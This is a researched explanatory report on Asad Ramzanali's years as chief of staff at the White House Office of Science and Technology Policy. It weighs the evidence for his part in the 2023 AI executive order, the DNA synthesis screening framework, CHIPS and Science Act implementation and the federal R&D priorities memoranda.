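# Asad Ramzanali at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2022–2025

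## Who is Asad Ramzanali, and what does OSTP's chief of staff do?

Asad Ramzanali is a technology policy specialist who served as chief of staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under President Joe Biden. OSTP advises the president on science and technology and helps coordinate federal agencies' work in those areas. Ramzanali joined in May 2022 to handle the office's relations with Congress, became chief of staff that November under director Arati Prabhakar, and later also held the title of deputy director for strategy. While he was there, OSTP worked on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the CHIPS and Science Act (which funded US semiconductor manufacturing in 2022), and the government's research priorities. He now directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

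OSTP published a great deal about its work in this period but rarely said who did what. How much of that work can be credited to its chief of staff depends first on what the office could do, and then on what the job involved.

### An advisory office

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's existing arrangements for science advice. Until then, each president could appoint science advisers or do without them, according to Blevins (2023) in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress's research service. The office is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that work directly for the president. By law, its director advises the president on the scientific and technical side of national issues, evaluates the federal research effort, and helps the president coordinate the agencies' research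 programs, but none of these duties includes the power to give an agency orders.

Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP under President Trump, described the job in much the same way at a Milken Institute (2025) event. He called OSTP one of four White House policy offices, alongside those for economic policy, domestic policy and national security. By his account, science and technology need their own office because so many agencies are involved in them, from the National Institutes of Health to the Department of Defense.

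OSTP's limits are clearest in the yearly budget. It can argue its case at every step, but it settles only the wording of one memorandum, which it writes with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Blevins describes four steps in OSTP's budget work. OSTP first asks agencies for their research priorities, and with OMB writes the memorandum setting out the administration's own. It then advises agencies as they draft their budgets, especially those with large research programs, but does not review the finished proposals before they go to OMB. Once OMB has them, OSTP helps check them against the president's plans, and it comments while agencies negotiate funding. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

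OSTP's own budget and staff are small. Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, and the president's budget had requested enough to support 46 full-time positions. But a staff list from October 2022 has 136 names. OSTP had not published a breakdown of its staff, but Blevins's analysis suggests that the office relied heavily on civil servants on loan from agencies, staff on temporary assignment from universities and elsewhere, and fellows whose salaries often come from scientific societies or foundations.

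OSTP also runs much of the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which agencies agree on research policy. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of the council's committees, though this perhaps gives the office little power beyond leading discussions. An older Congressional Research Service report, *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, recorded that some experts thought the council had too little authority over the agencies, and that some scientists wanted the director to have more say in the budget.

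Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP in 2025, under Trump, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the office has no formal power and controls no budget. It usually ends up, Ball says, as "little brother" to the National Security Council, the White House's foreign and defense policy staff, which has more people and more hard power. OSTP therefore has to gain influence in other ways. One is to give quick advice to senior White House officials, who work on very short timescales and turn to whoever can supply it, particularly on technical subjects where few of them have settled views. Another is to draft documents. Every agency sends comments on a draft, and the drafter decides between those that conflict. Ball was the drafter for most of the work on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

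Ball's testimony is about a different White House. He arrived after Biden had left office, and knows the Biden years from talking to people who were there. He is also not neutral about them. He argues that Kratsios's OSTP, with perhaps 25 or 30 people, did considerably more than Biden's did with about 150. But the point about drafting does not depend on Ball's politics. His interviewer recalls that Tom Kalil, the second in command at President Obama's OSTP, worked by the rule "Own the paper." If drafting mattered as much under Biden, the main thing to find out about any OSTP policy is who wrote the drafts.

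### The chief of staff's job

The law provides for a director, up to four associate directors and a chief technology officer, all subject to Senate confirmation. Each administration arranges the rest of the office as it likes, including the post of chief of staff, which therefore has no duties set by statute.

The closest thing to a job description is OSTP's January 2022 announcement introducing Marc Aidinoff, Ramzanali's predecessor. Aidinoff was to "coordinate the work of the Director" and of six divisions: climate and environment, energy, health and life sciences, science and society, technology, and policy. According to the announcement, this work included pandemic preparedness, cancer and "algorithmic accountability" (holding people answerable for what automated systems decide). A deputy chief of staff would help with day-to-day management.

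On paper, the job covered every subject in the office, but it is harder to tell what it involved in practice. "Coordinate" could mean anything from organizing the director's meetings to settling a dispute between two divisions over a draft, and the announcement, which dates from the tenure of an earlier director, Eric Lander, gives no example. OSTP listed no duties when it announced Ramzanali's appointment on November 15, 2022. He probably took over roughly the job that Aidinoff had held, but neither announcement confirms this.

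The chief of staff's job is easier to describe by what it left to other people. The director, Prabhakar, advised the president. She was also assistant to the president for science and technology and a member of the Cabinet, and she managed the National Science and Technology Council. The divisions handled the subject matter. OSTP's staff list for October 2, 2023 (OSTP, 2023) includes Deirdre Mulligan as principal deputy US chief technology officer, Wade Shen as director of the National AI Initiative Office, and Ben Buchanan as assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. Justina Gallegos was deputy director for industrial innovation, and Kei Koizumi was principal deputy director for policy. Several divisions had their own chiefs of staff, including Nik Marda in the Technology Division. By then, Alexandrine De Bianchi had taken over legislative affairs, Ramzanali's first job at OSTP.

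Other White House offices handled other parts of this work. OMB handled the budget. For semiconductors, Ryan Harper was the White House coordinator for CHIPS implementation and investment. The Plum Book, the government's directory of posts that political appointees may fill, lists him in the White House Office, not in OSTP (Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2024).

The announcement of Ramzanali's appointment says that "under Dr. Aidinoff's leadership" OSTP had revived the Cancer Moonshot, launched the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (five principles for the design and use of automated systems) and begun to carry out the CHIPS and Science Act. That phrase is a courtesy to a departing colleague, and such announcements are poor evidence of who did the work. The same phrase applied to Ramzanali would credit him with everything OSTP did over the next two years.

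### From Intuit to the White House

Ramzanali studied economics at the University of California, Los Angeles. As an undergraduate he interned in a US senator's district office. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), he counts the internship among the "many watershed moments" of his career. He then worked on the corporate strategy team at Intuit, which makes financial software. Next he worked on an investment program, with money from JPMorgan Chase, for young financial technology companies serving low-income Americans. According to Tech Policy Press' *Asad Ramzanali*, he helped set up and manage the program. The Center for Financial Services Innovation probably housed it. Polit's *Asad Ramzanali Joins Eshoo's Office as Tech Policy Adviser* lists the center as a former employer but does not mention the program. Ramzanali took a master's degree in public policy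 at Harvard because, in the Roosevelt Institute's words, he wanted his impact to "scale."

Ramzanali then worked in Congress for four years. He was first a legislative fellow for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, working on technology and banking. He then joined the office of Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who represented much of Silicon Valley and was a senior member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He started as her senior technology policy adviser and rose to legislative director.

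World Science Forum's *Mr Asad Ramzanali*, a speaker's page from his time at OSTP, says of his years as a congressional aide that he "authored several pieces of legislation that were signed into law," on AI, research and development, privacy, broadband and semiconductors. Neither that page, his other published biographies nor OSTP's announcement names any of the bills. Only members of Congress can introduce bills, so "authored" presumably means that he drafted text for Eshoo or Schatz, which is ordinary work for legislative staff and rarely earns them public credit. The claim is plausible, but nobody can check it without the bills' titles. Eshoo's legislative record can't confirm it, because a legislative director may have written one bill in full and barely seen the next.

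According to ExecutiveGov, Ramzanali joined OSTP as director of legislative affairs in May 2022. The Senate confirmed Prabhakar as director on September 22, and Ramzanali became chief of staff less than eight weeks later. The timing suggests that Prabhakar chose him, though the announcement does not identify who made the choice. He was still director of legislative affairs when Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August and when the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came out in October.

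The biographies don't give the date Ramzanali left OSTP. Biden's term ended on January 20, 2025, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Asad Ramzanali* lists the OSTP post as his most recent job before his current one. He also advises the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, on AI for one of its residency programs.

### When did he become deputy director for strategy?

The staff list of October 2, 2023 gives Ramzanali's title only as "Chief of Staff." The next dated record, the Plum Book that GPO released on December 12, 2024, lists him as "Special Assistant to the President and Chief of Staff and Deputy Director for Strategy." The book shows who held each post on July 16, 2024, according to Eno Transportation Weekly's *"Plum Book" of Administration Jobs Released*. He therefore most likely received the longer title between October 2023 and July 2024.

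That assumes the October list gives full titles, which it seems to do. It lists Prabhakar as both assistant to the president and director, and Danielle Carnival, who worked on the Cancer Moonshot, with both a presidential rank and a deputy directorship. An undated biography, The Conference Board's *Asad Ramzanali*, calls him "Special Assistant to the President and Chief of Staff," with no mention of strategy. Perhaps the presidential rank came first and the strategy title later, or somebody shortened the title.

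Besides Ramzanali's entry, the Plum Book lists a "Chief of Staff" post at OSTP, which it marks as vacant. Koizumi similarly has a new, longer title, special assistant to the president and principal deputy director for science, society, and policy, while the old policy post is vacant. The two changes may have been part of one reshuffle at the top of the office. No source dates the change more closely or describes what a deputy director for strategy did.

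The title does show that he ranked high in the office. In July 2024 every Senate-confirmed post at OSTP below the director's was vacant, and of the other OSTP posts in the Plum Book, only Ramzanali's and Koizumi's were held by political appointees at the higher of the two usual levels. The book omits many people who worked there, so it doesn't show the full hierarchy. Rank may not have mattered much, though. Ball had expected to need a promotion to special assistant to be effective at OSTP, but found that "no one cares." Former OSTP staff from earlier administrations had told him much the same about job titles in the White House.

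### Three grades of evidence

With duties this loosely described, a claim about Ramzanali's part in any policy can rest on three quite different kinds of support.

The best evidence is that he is *named in a source*, meaning that a document, a colleague or Ramzanali himself ties him to a particular piece of work. His appointments are on record in this way, but it still matters who is describing him. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the line about authoring legislation is probably his own description of his work and should carry less weight than a colleague's account or a signed memorandum.

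Much more of the record concerns *work done by the office during his tenure*, such as OSTP's part in the AI executive order. A source may prove that OSTP wrote a report or ran a meeting while Ramzanali was chief of staff without showing whether he was involved.

Other claims about Ramzanali's work can only be *inferred from the post*. A chief of staff who coordinated the Technology Division would probably have known about the drafting of an AI policy, and may have settled disputes over it. Such inferences are often reasonable, but they can be wrong in a particular case because chiefs of staff delegate, and the Technology Division had its own chief of staff.

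## What did OSTP do on the AI executive order, and what was Ramzanali's part?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a document of about 20,000 words that assigned AI-related tasks to most federal departments. Ramzanali had been OSTP's chief of staff for almost a year. OSTP helped prepare the order and then had to deliver several of the products it called for. If Ramzanali influenced AI policy, his influence should be easiest to find in this work.

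### From principles to an order

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement of principles, in October 2022, a month before Ramzanali took over. Part of it gained force a year later through the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required OMB to set minimum practices for agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. Those practices drew on the Blueprint and on a risk framework from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where appropriate, an agency would have to tell people that it was using AI, check the system for discrimination, and have a human reconsider adverse decisions.

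ChatGPT came out between the two documents. In March 2023 Prabhakar demonstrated it to Biden on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to a Wired interview by Steven Levy that the newsletter Ben's Bites shared. Her team asked the chatbot to explain a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to a first grader, then to draft a Supreme Court brief about it. They also produced a song about the case in the style of Bruce Springsteen and a picture of Biden's dog behind the Oval Office desk. Prabhakar said the main change afterward was in Biden's "sense of urgency."

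The administration first sought voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Seven, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in July 2023, and the number had reached 15 by mid-November. In an August 2023 Associated Press interview, published by Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, Prabhakar said that market realities limit how far any company can go and that the executive branch and Congress also had to act. She said only "fast" when asked about the timing of further measures, including Biden's planned order.

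### Who led the drafting

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff for policy, led the work. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits him with a "government-wide policy effort" and notes that Politico called him Biden's "AI Whisperer." Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was announcing that it had hired him, so it had reason to praise him, but the order supports the claim. It set up a White House AI Council to coordinate AI policy across the government and made the holder of Reed's post its chair. Prabhakar was one of 28 other named members.

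The Associated Press account from the day of the signing, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), also centers on Reed and his boss, Jeff Zients. It describes months of meetings and a final Oval Office review that ran 70 minutes instead of 30. It quotes no serving OSTP official. Former president Obama, whom Biden had asked for help, joined conversations with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*.

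Reed in turn called Elizabeth Kelly, of the White House's economic policy staff, a "driving force" behind the order. The Washington Times (2024) reported the comment when she became head of the government's new AI Safety Institute.

Ben Buchanan's work on the order could count as OSTP's or as Reed's, because he seems to have held two titles during the drafting. The distinction may not have mattered much to the people involved. OSTP's staff list of October 2, 2023 lists him as an assistant director, but a podcast on Audioboom introduced him as Biden's special adviser on AI, a post he had held since that June. At a December 2024 event, a speaker said he worked in the office of the White House chief of staff, according to a transcript from The Cipher Brief (2024).

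OSTP therefore contributed to the order, perhaps substantially, but did not run the process. It probably had the most say over the parts it would later have to carry out, though it isn't clear from these accounts who drafted which section.

### The reporting duty for the largest models

The order's most direct demand on AI companies was to tell the government about their most powerful models. The Biden administration based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense. The Commerce Department was to collect reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

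A company had to report its training plans and how it protected them from attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and how it guarded them, along with the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and longer in practice.

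The section required companies to report but gave nobody the power to stop a release. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company had to disclose only the tests it had already chosen to run. At a Carnegie Endowment event two weeks after the signing, Prabhakar described the aim as giving the government "awareness when a new frontier AI model is being trained" (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, *The Future of AI Governance*, 2023). OSTP had no formal role under this section. Commerce set the thresholds in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence.

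### OSTP's assignments

OSTP's own tasks were less famous. The order set its deadlines in days from the signing, which gives these dates for the main ones:

| Assignment | Due | Lead | OSTP's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority areas for AI hiring | December 14, 2023 | OSTP and OMB | Joint lead |
| AI and technology talent task force | December 14, 2023 | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Helped convene it |
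| Council on agencies' use of AI | December 29, 2023 | OMB | Vice chair |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | March 28, 2024 | OMB | Coordinated with OMB |
| Screening framework for synthetic DNA | April 27, 2024 | OSTP | Lead |
| Report on AI in scientific research | April 27, 2024 | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Housed the council's staff |
| Report on AI in criminal justice | October 29, 2024 | Attorney General | Consulted |

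Prabhakar told Levy in 2024 that agencies had met all the 90-day deadlines. In Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024), she said a public call for applicants had brought in "a huge number of really exciting resumes," but she did not say how many people the government had hired. Meanwhile, OSTP was failing to fill its own most prominent technology post, US chief technology officer. Prabhakar blamed candidates' financial ties to the industry, and admitted to Levy that the office had spent a lot of time searching without success.

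The president's council of outside science advisers had to write the report on AI in research. The report was to cover what hinders the use of AI and what practices would keep that use responsible. OSTP could influence the report through the council's executive director, Lara Campbell, who was on OSTP's staff.

OSTP also did AI work outside the order. Prabhakar told Hendrix that by June 2024 the office was pressing companies to act against AI-generated sexual images of real people. Some payment processors' terms already banned transactions involving such images. OSTP and the White House Gender Policy Council wanted the processors to enforce those terms, but OSTP could only ask them to do so.

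### One assignment from start to finish

OSTP most clearly led the work on the DNA framework. Laboratories order custom DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) from commercial suppliers. The fear is that someone could order the pieces of a dangerous virus, and that AI could make it easier to work out which pieces to order. The executive order gave Prabhakar 180 days to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to check who their customers were and what they were buying. She had to consult eight named officials, including the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence.

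A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council produced the framework, according to *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a customer page from the supplier Eurofins Genomics. The page gets the executive order's date wrong, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because OSTP usually brings agencies together through the council. Greg McKelvey, listed as OSTP's assistant director for biosecurity in October 2023, would have been an obvious person to do the daily work.

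The deadline fell on a Saturday, and OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out the following Monday, April 29. The framework only recommends that suppliers screen their orders. But within another 180 days, federal agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

OSTP revised the text that September. The revision clarified that suppliers should confirm every customer's identity but need not investigate whether customers are legitimate when they order certain sequences that pose no known risk. The revision also gave federally funded researchers until April 2025 to comply. Suppliers certify their own compliance. For example, Twist Bioscience (2024) signed a one-page statement on October 16 that it screens orders for worrying sequences, checks the customers who place them, and reports orders that look illegitimate.

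None of the sources on the framework mentions Ramzanali, so any part he had in it can only be inferred from his post. Somebody had to collect comments from eight departments and agencies before the deadline, decide which disputes Prabhakar needed to settle herself, and mediate if OSTP's health and national security staff disagreed. The later grace period may have been a response to complaints, which a senior official would have had to weigh. Ramzanali plausibly did some of this, since his job as chief of staff was to coordinate the director's work with that of the divisions.

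### Evidence of Ramzanali's part

No document, speech or colleague's account found so far ties Ramzanali to the order as a whole, either. Boak and O'Brien do not mention him, and neither does Prabhakar in her Carnegie remarks or her interviews with the Associated Press, Levy and Hendrix.

Her silence about Ramzanali is weak evidence about his role, because she rarely names staff. She credits Danielle Carnival for work on cancer and praises Kelly's start at the AI Safety Institute, but she doesn't mention Buchanan either, though he was the White House's AI adviser. Ramzanali may have spent much of 2023 on the order, or he may have kept the rest of OSTP running while other people worked on it; either would have been a sensible use of a chief of staff.

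### Three complaints about the order

Some early reaction to the order was positive. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, quoted the view that this was "really the first time where the government is ahead of things." Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order.

Some thought the order was too burdensome. Companies had wanted the government to focus on specific risks and work out how existing laws applied to AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025). Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later summed up Biden's approach as "Be cautious about cautiously proceeding with caution." Prabhakar answered in the Hendrix interview that the country did not have to choose between its values and innovation. She often compared AI to medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a potion and nobody knew what it would do.

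The order's text only partly supports this complaint. It mostly instructed agencies, and the duties it placed directly on companies mainly concerned reporting. But it also directed officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, so companies had some reason to expect heavier rules later.

Others doubted that the government could carry it out. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, saw "a huge gap between goals and reality," as quoted in ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). Daniel Ho of Stanford pointed out that Washington had struggled to implement earlier AI orders, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*. Prabhakar could reply that agencies were meeting their deadlines, and OSTP's DNA framework did arrive almost exactly on time.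 That is a fair answer to Ho but a weaker one to Castro, because many of the deadlines were for reports and plans. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped write the administration's AI principles, told the Associated Press that police and border agencies' use of AI was among the hardest problems inside government, and the order's main response on criminal justice was to require a report.

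Any later president could also cancel the order. The administration knew this and wanted Congress to legislate. Prabhakar was still asking for laws on privacy and other AI harms in June 2024.

### Revocation, and what outlasted it

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists the revocation among the steps the new administration took against what it saw as regulatory obstacles. On January 23, Trump signed a replacement order, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," as Axios reported. That order resulted in the AI Action Plan. OSTP led the work on the plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The office had also helped prepare Biden's AI policy, but it now had a new director.

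The DNA framework only briefly outlasted the order behind it. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The grace period for researchers had ended at most about five weeks earlier. The new administration kept the idea of screening and wanted to take it further, asking for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed this in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because OSTP's version covered only federally funded research and a private buyer could ignore it. ARI wanted Congress to give the government clear authority over DNA synthesis in general, including the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

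The replacement framework was slow to come. In September 2026, the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page on the site of ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, still carried a notice that an update would follow "once the new framework is available."

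## What did OSTP do on the CHIPS and Science Act and research priorities while Ramzanali was there?

The CHIPS and Science Act is a law, so Trump could not cancel it with a signature, as he could Biden's AI order. Congress had already provided the money for its semiconductor programs when Biden signed it on August 9, 2022. OSTP said that day that it was prepared to "help lead its implementation" (White House, 2022). But the Commerce Department ran the largest programs, and the act's plans for science depended on yearly budgets that OSTP does not control.

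### Money for chips, targets for science

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the semiconductor half of the act, which Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023) break down by department in *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Commerce Department received $39 billion to subsidize companies that build or equip chip factories in the United States, and $11 billion for research and development. The rest went to the Defense Department ($2 billion), the State Department ($500 million) and workforce training at the National Science Foundation, or NSF ($200 million). Chipmakers could also claim a tax credit worth 25% of what they invested in factories. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost another $24.5 billion by 2027.

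Congress wanted to reverse the decline in the US share of the world's chipmaking capacity, which had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020 while production concentrated in East Asia. A company that took a subsidy under the act could not expand its more advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and could not use the money to buy back its own shares.

In the science half of the act, Congress authorized rising budgets for NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science, and NIST. These budgets were only targets, because an authorization permits spending up to a certain sum but Congress still has to appropriate the money each year. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* puts the authorized total for the three agencies at $26.8 billion for fiscal year 2024 and $28.8 billion for 2025. NSF's share over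 the five years from 2023 to 2027 is $81 billion.

### How far NSF fell short

NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, had the largest gap. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Authorized by the act | Requested by Biden | Appropriated by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $10.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
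| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $11.3 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $9.1 billion |

Congress also gave NSF a one-time supplement of about $1 billion in 2023, which is not in the table. By 2025 the agency received 54% of the authorized amount. After inflation, its budget was about 7% smaller than in 2022, the year the act passed.

Prabhakar blamed Congress, telling Hendrix in June 2024 that federal research had taken "a very significant cut" because of Republicans' budget caps, in the same week that China announced a 10% increase. The caps are only part of the explanation, because Biden never requested the full authorized amount either. In March 2023, before the debt-ceiling deal set the caps, he sent Congress a 2024 budget with $4.3 billion less for NSF than the act authorized. These requests don't show what OSTP wanted, because the president and OMB had the final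 say.

The shortfall was also predictable. Congress had authorized large increases for NSF in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and each time it appropriated less. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts doubt extra money would lead to much more discovery, but NSF probably could have found uses for it. Goetzel writes in *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* that in fiscal year 2021 NSF turned down more than 4,000 proposals that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better, worth a total of $4.1 billion.

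The gap widened after Biden left office. The Baker Institute's *Put the Science (and Education) Back in CHIPS and Science* had urged the incoming administration and Congress to provide $81 billion for NSF over the next five years. Trump instead requested $3.9 billion of the $17.8 billion authorized for 2026. The House committee proposed $7 billion, and the Senate committee proposed $9 billion.

### The steering council

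OSTP had a formal role in implementing the semiconductor half of the act. The White House's *Executive Order on the Implementation of the CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), signed on August 25, created a steering council co-chaired by OSTP's director, the president's national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council. The other members included the secretaries of commerce, defense and state and the director of NSF.

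The council's job was to "coordinate policy development." The order did not change any agency's legal powers, and it required OMB's director to monitor how agencies spent the money. OSTP could therefore argue about what kinds of chips the country needed, but a new office at Commerce's NIST awarded the grants. That office opened its first call for applications on February 28, 2023.

The council first met on October 6, 2022, within days of Prabhakar's arrival. The White House's *Readout of the First Meeting of the CHIPS Implementation Steering Council* (2022) records that she asked for clear objectives on capability and capacity and a continued commitment to research. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the plan for the subsidies. Ramzanali isn't among the 17 participants the readout names, but his absence from the list means little because most of them ran or helped run departments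 and agencies, and he was still OSTP's head of legislative affairs.

OSTP described its contribution to the council as technical advice. The month after the signing, two senior OSTP officials, Alondra Nelson and Morgan Dwyer, promised "deep technical subject-matter expertise" (Nelson and Dwyer 2022). Nelson had been running the office until Prabhakar arrived, and Dwyer worked on national security.

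### A strategy for chip research

Nelson and Dwyer were also asking for public comments on a draft strategy for microelectronics research. A 2021 defense law had required the strategy, so the project was older than the CHIPS and Science Act. The final version came out in March 2024, about 18 months after the draft.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024) covers five years and has four goals:

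- speed up research on future generations of chips, including new materials, design tools and ways of packaging several chips together;
- connect the facilities that researchers need, from small university laboratories to full-scale production equipment;
- train more technical workers;
- move inventions into American industry faster.

The second goal addresses the problem that a researcher may build one working device in a university laboratory and still have no way to test whether a factory could make it by the million. A leading-edge factory complex costs tens of billions of dollars, and according to the strategy, only three companies in the world compete to make the newest processors. The strategy therefore calls for shared prototyping facilities for the stage between laboratory and factory, and for cheaper access to design tools for universities and small firms.

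The strategy served to coordinate the $11 billion of CHIPS research funding with work already funded by other agencies, such as NSF, the Energy Department and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. It gave no agency new money. Congress created OSTP to do this sort of coordination. Lisa Friedersdorf of OSTP co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the strategy, with Jason Boehm of Commerce and Carl McCants of Defense. Dana Weinstein was the other OSTP participant. The strategy lists Prabhakar as chair of the parent council and Koizumi as its acting executive director.

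Steve Welby, OSTP's deputy director for national security, spoke publicly for the strategy. In the White House announcement, he called it a "whole-of-government strategy" and said the task now was to carry it out. Ramzanali isn't named in the announcement or on the strategy's roster, which lists dozens of officials down to staff level. This is more significant than his absence from the steering council's meeting. He may have cleared the text or hurried it along, as a chief of staff would, but other people wrote it.

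### Ramzanali's link to the act

As OSTP's head of legislative affairs in the summer of 2022, Ramzanali could well have dealt with congressional staff over the act's final text. He became chief of staff about three months before Commerce invited the first applications for subsidies, and held the post for most of the act's implementation under Biden. No source found so far credits him with a decision, meeting or draft, so he is linked to the act only by the posts he held and when he held them.

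Ramzanali may have helped design part of the CHIPS program before he joined the White House. His OSTP-era biography credits him with unnamed semiconductor legislation. According to Sargent and colleagues, the 2021 defense law authorized the chip programs without providing money, and the 2022 act then funded them. Ramzanali was working on Capitol Hill when the defense law passed. If the biography refers to that law, he did help design part of the program, but it could refer to something much smaller.

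### What the priorities memoranda asked for on AI

OSTP had a more direct say in the yearly R&D priorities memorandum that it writes with OMB. The memorandum usually goes out in the summer, while agencies are drafting their budgets. The president's request is due in early February, and Congress then decides what to fund, as the Computing Research Association's *Biden Administration Releases R&D Priorities Memo for Next Year’s Budget Request* (2023) explains. A memorandum from August 2023 therefore concerned money agencies could not spend before October 2024.

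Agencies have to fit the memorandum's priorities within spending levels that OMB sets separately, so an agency that does more on one priority generally has to cut back elsewhere.

Two of these memoranda date from Ramzanali's time at OSTP, and they treat AI very differently. The July 2022 memorandum, *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2024 Budget* (Young and Nelson, 2022), set seven priorities, beginning with pandemics, cancer and climate change. AI was not one of them. The closest was national security and technological competitiveness, which included a passage on "critical and emerging technologies."

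Thirteen months later, Young and Prabhakar (2023) again set seven priorities in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, this time with AI first. They told agencies to fund research to help regulators deal with AI's threats to safety, privacy, civil rights and democracy, to try out AI in government services and measure the results, and to develop "trustworthy, powerful advanced AI systems" for large national goals. Separately, under national security, they asked for work on the effects of AI and autonomous systems.

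The release of ChatGPT between the two memoranda probably explains most of the change. OSTP also had a new director, Prabhakar, and this was the first memorandum she signed. Taylor (2023) notes that it was less than half as long as the previous one and said agencies would have to make "clear choices" under new spending limits. It also required more evidence of compliance. Agencies had been asked in 2022 to note where their budgets addressed the priorities, but now they had to add an addendum explaining how each level of funding would do so.

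The list of priorities may have had little practical effect. The Washington lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates observed in its *Policy Update* (2023) that the list came later than usual, when many agencies were already far along with their drafts. A high place on the list also doesn't guarantee money. For example, Biden's next request for NSF as a whole was lower than the one before.

Five days after the memorandum's date, Welby presented its priorities at a DARPA conference, with slides titled *Federal Research and Development Priorities for Fiscal Year 2025* (Welby, 2023). As chief of staff, Ramzanali would normally have seen the memorandum before his director signed it, but nothing connects him with its wording.

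AI remained a research priority after Biden left office. McKenzie (2025), in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*, reported that Kratsios and Trump's budget director had put it among their top priorities. Their next memorandum, the White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 RD Priorities Memorandum* (2026), directed agencies to favor the physical sciences and computer science in both the amount and the share of their funding, a more specific budget instruction than the 2023 list of activities.

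### AI Aspirations

OSTP returned to the benefits of AI on June 13, 2024, with a one-day conference in Washington called "AI Aspirations: R&D for Public Missions." Prabhakar told Hendrix that the executive order had begun to address AI's risks and that the conference was about "the other side of the equation." She promised seven stories about what AI could do for the public if the government did not leave the work to the market. The proposals included faster drug development, education tailored to each student, and more detailed weather prediction.

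She argued that chatbots alone would not deliver most of this. A better weather model has to learn from sensor readings, and a model for designing drugs needs biological and clinical data. Companies that train models on text from the internet may have little reason to collect either. Another speaker, Evelyn Wang, who ran the Energy Department's advanced research agency, talked about using AI to improve the electricity grid. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, who also spoke, wanted it to make Medicare, student loans and disaster relief easier to use.

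The conference was partly an appeal for money. Prabhakar, while complaining about the cuts to research, said it was meant to remind people how big the opportunities were and how much work remained. Hendrix names nine of the dozens of speakers, and Ramzanali is not among them. He may have helped plan the event, but that is a guess based on his job, since chiefs of staff often plan events that include cabinet secretaries and senators.

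### The NAIRR pilot

Research of this kind also needs computing power, and few universities can afford as much as AI companies use. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to help by letting researchers apply to use computers, data and other tools that government agencies and companies contribute. NSF runs it as a pilot, which Executive Order 14110 required the agency to start.

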